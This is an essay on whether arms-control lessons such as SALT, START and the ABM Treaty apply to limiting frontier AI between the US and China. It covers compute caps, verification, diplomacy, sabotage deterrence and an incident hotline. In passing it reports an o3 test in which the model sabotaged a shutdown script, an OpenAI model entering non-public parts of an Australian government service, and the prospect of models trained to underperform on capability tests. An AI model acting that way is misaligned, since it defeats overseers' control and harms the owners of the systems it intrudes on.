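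A cap on training is harder to maintain than a launcher limit for other reasons too. A MIRV program needed visible flight tests, and throw-weight limited what it could achieve, whereas a better algorithm needs no visible test. Once the algorithm exists, it can improve every later training run at almost no cost, and others may copy it. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it run longer, which a cap on training does not restrict.

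*T* may shrink as AI systems do more of the research. Progress accelerated without additional compute in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a forecast.

### Alternatives to a fixed cap

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap on training compute as training becomes more efficient. At Tadepalli's central estimate, the cap would have to fall by 60 percent a year to keep effective compute constant. START I's limits also tightened on a schedule, but its negotiators did not have to guess how fast warheads would improve. If the negotiators of an AI agreement assumed that efficiency would double every nine months and it actually doubled every four, a training run at the cap after two years would have about ten times the effective compute they intended.

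As the cap falls, inspectors also have to look for smaller sites. If the first cap allowed a run on 100,000 chips, a run of the same length could use only 10,000 after 30 months and 1,000 after five years. By then a forbidden run could fit in a building too small for satellites to identify reliably.

Capping each training run would not stop countries from accumulating chips. Gan models a full pause in which compute keeps doubling every six months. If a country six months behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need a year to catch up. If it resumed two years later, it would need less than six months. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an agreement should limit the growth of chip stocks as well as their use.

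Governments could instead try to slow efficiency gains by restricting research. Barnett proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work because few people can advance the frontier. But governments would struggle to prove that they had no secret programs, and the method would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studying how to verify such limits could also teach people how to evade them.

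Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to know that they were testing the right model without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. Testing a finished model also comes late, and Barnett points out that a state could hardly prove it had deleted every copy of a model that failed.

A government might also train or adjust a model to do badly on the test. START I dealt with a similar trick by setting a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight. An AI agreement could presume a minimum capability from a model's training compute, whatever its test results. The two governments would have to agree on *T* to set that minimum.

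## Whether AI powers would agree, and keep to an agreement

Even if inspectors could verify compliance with a limit on AI, the United States and China would still have to want one. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what either could build.

### The talks so far

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, President Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

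MacCarthy and Schonander trace the push for new talks to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in software. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in Beijing in May. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

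When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

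Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Reuters reported that Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or any joint decision to do what Xi proposed. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

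The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the reported agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Xinhua does not mention it.

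The two governments' accounts had differed before. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that after the May summit the White House claimed the two governments shared the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not confirm this. In 1972 Brezhnev agreed orally not to enlarge missiles significantly, but the Soviet Union still deployed the SS-19. An oral understanding about "human control" is unlikely to be more effective, because human control is a vaguer idea than the size of a missile.

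### What would need a treaty

Others have proposed going further. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined an American law under which outsiders would test the most advanced models and the government could block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

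Most of these ideas do not need a treaty.

| Measure | What it requires | Does it depend on the other country? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods for testing models | A decision by each government | Hardly |
| AI incident channel | An executive agreement, like the 1963 hotline | Yes, to report incidents and answer calls |
| Statement on human control of weapons | A joint announcement | Partly, and neither side can check |
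| Amodei's tests and waiting periods | An act of Congress | No, but American companies would bear the delay alone |
| Developing tools to pace AI | Money and research | Not until governments use them |
| Verified cap on training or chips | A treaty, or approval by both houses of Congress, as in 1972 | Entirely |

### The conditions behind SALT

Hatz finds that scholars compare AI to nuclear technology because both are transformative, have civilian and military uses, and could cause global harm. They also agree on the main differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies build it, and there is no consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Several of these differences affect conditions that helped make SALT possible.

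ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* points out that serious negotiation began only when the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Moscow rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues covered in Hatz's review. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says that China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them, and concludes that it would welcome limits because they would slow the leader.

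Which of these precedents applies depends on the type of limit. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have the same objection Moscow had in 1946. Under a cap on the size of both countries' training runs, China could catch up to the cap, and Washington would have more reason to object.

Parity may also be more dangerous in AI than it was in missiles. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz describes, find particular dangers in technology races between closely matched competitors. Once both superpowers could retaliate, a few dozen extra missiles gained neither much. But if a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, two equal rivals would find it very hard to slow down.

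Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more cautious, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). This difference need not prevent an agreement. Kosygin rejected Robert McNamara's argument against missile defenses in 1967, but Moscow signed the ABM Treaty five years later. Washington and Beijing also seem to share a fear that others will get hold of powerful models. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep the models from "nonstate actors". This resembles the superpowers' interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons more than their interest in limiting their own arsenals.

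Both countries could also lose control of their models. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose arms control, cite a 2025 test in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. Even when told to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs. The test was contrived, but a model that escaped its makers' control would endanger both countries, whichever had built it.

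*State ownership.* Eoin McNamara notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) that governments own nuclear weapons, while companies develop most advanced AI. The US government can still control those companies. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had released to the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on that model but still limited the other to approved American users.

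Private ownership matters more for the cost of an agreement. Governments saved money by building fewer missiles, but a limit on training AI models would leave companies with fewer products to sell, so each government would face strong opposition at home. Chinese developers also let anyone download nearly all their models, and neither government can recall a model once it is published.

New nuclear capabilities generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield, while new AI capabilities arrive every few months, according to ChinaTalk. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. ChinaTalk calls it "absurd" to expect either country to restrain itself before progress has obviously leveled off. But the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses while they were still immature, and restricted kinds that nobody had yet invented. However, both governments doubted that the missile defenses of the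 day would work, whereas few people doubt that AI works.

The condition that there be two main parties fits AI fairly well. The United States and China lead the field, much as the superpowers led in nuclear weapons in 1972. But the most important suppliers of chips and chip-making machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so an agreement would need cooperation from governments outside it.

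### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign an AI agreement intending to break it. They expect American companies to obey because courts enforce the law, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing attack without any change an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of this part of their paper, and that its ideas came from a conversation one of them had with Claude. They would rather deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and skilled workers for as long as possible, and they cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years.

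They compare China to the Soviet Union, whose compliance they call extremely poor, but the record is more mixed. The Soviet Union built the banned Krasnoyarsk radar, and Russia later built the banned 9M729 missile. But the Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and stayed just below SALT II's limit on MIRVed ICBMs. The United States was also able to leave the ABM and INF treaties when it wanted to.

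The policy they prefer is also hard to enforce. They mention three men in Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organizations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States can trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, it might also trace them well enough to support a limit.

The best reply to this is that a leaky embargo is more useful than a leaky treaty. An embargo that lets through a tenth of the restricted chips still keeps out the rest, but if a tenth of the chips escape a treaty that has stopped all other large training runs, the cheater may be conducting the only one in the world. The 9M729 case also shows that a violation can go on for years before the other side publicly accuses the violator. A modest limit could survive that delay, but a ban on the most powerful models might not. Dodge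 and Hochberg's argument is therefore strongest against the most ambitious agreements and weak against a channel for reporting incidents.

### Exchanges, parallel steps or binding limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue in which technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how they prevent errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions or discuss export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each country would take precautions because they were worth taking, whatever the other did.

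This avoids the problem of cheating, but only where the precaution is already in a country's own interest. Testing a model before release protects Americans even if China tests nothing, but delaying a more powerful model for six months might be worthwhile only if China delayed too. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They reply that governments that trust each other so little have to start smaller.

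Even technical exchange requires some trust. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple safety technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close cooperation that could expose secrets. Sharing a method for testing whether an AI model can break into computers might likewise reveal how to break into them.

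Eoin McNamara suggests a middle course, the old idea of graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps encouraging others to match it. He thinks the European Union might be the most likely to begin, since it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. But because it is behind, the leading powers lose little by ignoring it, which weakens the plan. In 1991, by contrast, the United States moved first by withdrawing its tactical nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev followed within days.

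Advocates of binding limits argue that voluntary steps penalize whoever is more careful. MIRI, the institute where Barnett works, wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people and to verify the halt. Its case rests on the premise that losing control of such a system would be irreversible, in which case governments cannot wait a decade for small exchanges to build trust. Anyone who shares that premise should accept the drawbacks of an intrusive treaty, but neither government has shown that it holds this view.

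Other proposals offer countries something in return for restraint. Hatz describes an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI and share its benefits. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. An NPT+ might attract countries without advanced models, but China already has them and would bargain as a rival.

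### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then disable power supplies with cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. Knowing this, no country would try to build such an AI.

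Whether the threat is believable depends on what sabotage could achieve and what it might start. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *r* that its rival's project will succeed, and that this would cost it *L*. An attack would stop the project with probability *s*, but would start a war costing *W* with probability *e*. Attacking looks worthwhile when

*r* × *s* × *L* > *e* × *W*

If *r* is 20 percent, *s* is 50 percent and the two losses are equal, the government should attack only if the risk of war is below 10 percent. Secret sabotage might meet that condition, but bombing a data center in China or the United States probably would not.

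The greatest practical difficulty is knowing when to act. Radars can detect missiles in flight, but outsiders cannot tell whether a training run is about to produce a dangerous model. An unsure government might attack an ordinary commercial project or wait too long. Supporters can answer that spies and hackers would provide some warning, and that deterrence needs only a reasonable chance of discovery. This answer is fair for a project with thousands of employees, but less so for a better algorithm that a few people keep secret.

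MAIM could also make a crisis less stable. Vulnerable missile silos gave an attacker a reason to strike first, and exposed data centers might do the same. Each country would have reason to bury or hide its data centers, which would weaken the deterrent and make any agreement harder to check. Hatz also describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues to deter attacks on AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centers stay vulnerable and their owners believe rivals would attack them.

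Still, a government that feared losing everything to a rival's AI might attempt sabotage even without an announced doctrine. Mutual vulnerability could even help negotiations. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each could destroy the other. Countries afraid of sabotage might want inspectors to confirm that their projects were harmless, although what the inspectors learned could also help a saboteur.

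### A hotline for AI incidents

The incident channel could be useful sooner than any limit. Bessent said it would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. But according to EconoTimes, the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

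An incident in June 2026 shows how hard the criteria would be to write. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI reported the incident, and might not have wanted to. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also depended on a government knowing about an incident and being willing to report it.

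China's record with crisis calls is also discouraging. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone for hours. The two defense ministries set up a direct line in 2008. In August 2022 China canceled several military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart the same day. China refused, and its defense ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

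That explanation suggests that Beijing treats talks as a sign of good relations and withholds them when relations are bad, which is when a crisis line is most needed. Still, China agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

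The channel would therefore be safer if it did not depend on leaders' willingness to talk. It could work like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with standard written notices, a list of reportable incidents and staff on duty around the clock. A government could still keep an incident secret, but receiving a notice would no longer look like a political favor.

### Could Beijing rely on an American promise?

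Dodge and Hochberg ask whether Washington could trust China, but China would also have doubts about Washington. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which never voted on SALT II and would probably have rejected the missile defense agreements on which START II came to depend. Trump might have some of the advantage that hawkish presidents have in getting treaties approved, but he could not count on Democrats' support. Reuters reported that their Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment".

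A president could make an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, but the next president could drop it just as easily. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, which is one advantage of starting with domestic law. China could watch American companies obey the law before deciding whether to do the same. Xi has no opposition party or independent legislature to overcome, so he could promise more quickly, but nothing at home would stop him from changing his mind.

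Even a ratified treaty would probably have a withdrawal clause. The ABM and INF treaties allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, and the United States withdrew from both. Building a missile defense takes years, so leaving the ABM Treaty gave the United States no sudden advantage. But six months could be a long time in AI. At the rates given in the previous section, the effective compute of the largest training runs would grow by a factor of about three and a half in that time without a cap. A country that had kept all its chips could also start a forbidden training run on the day the notice expired.

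A longer notice period would help only if the country leaving obeyed it. A better safeguard would be to make breakout slow. For example, both countries could store some of their chips under joint guard, or build data centers that cannot easily combine their chips for one large run. Each side would then have time to respond if the other left, and would depend less on what a future president or party leader might do.
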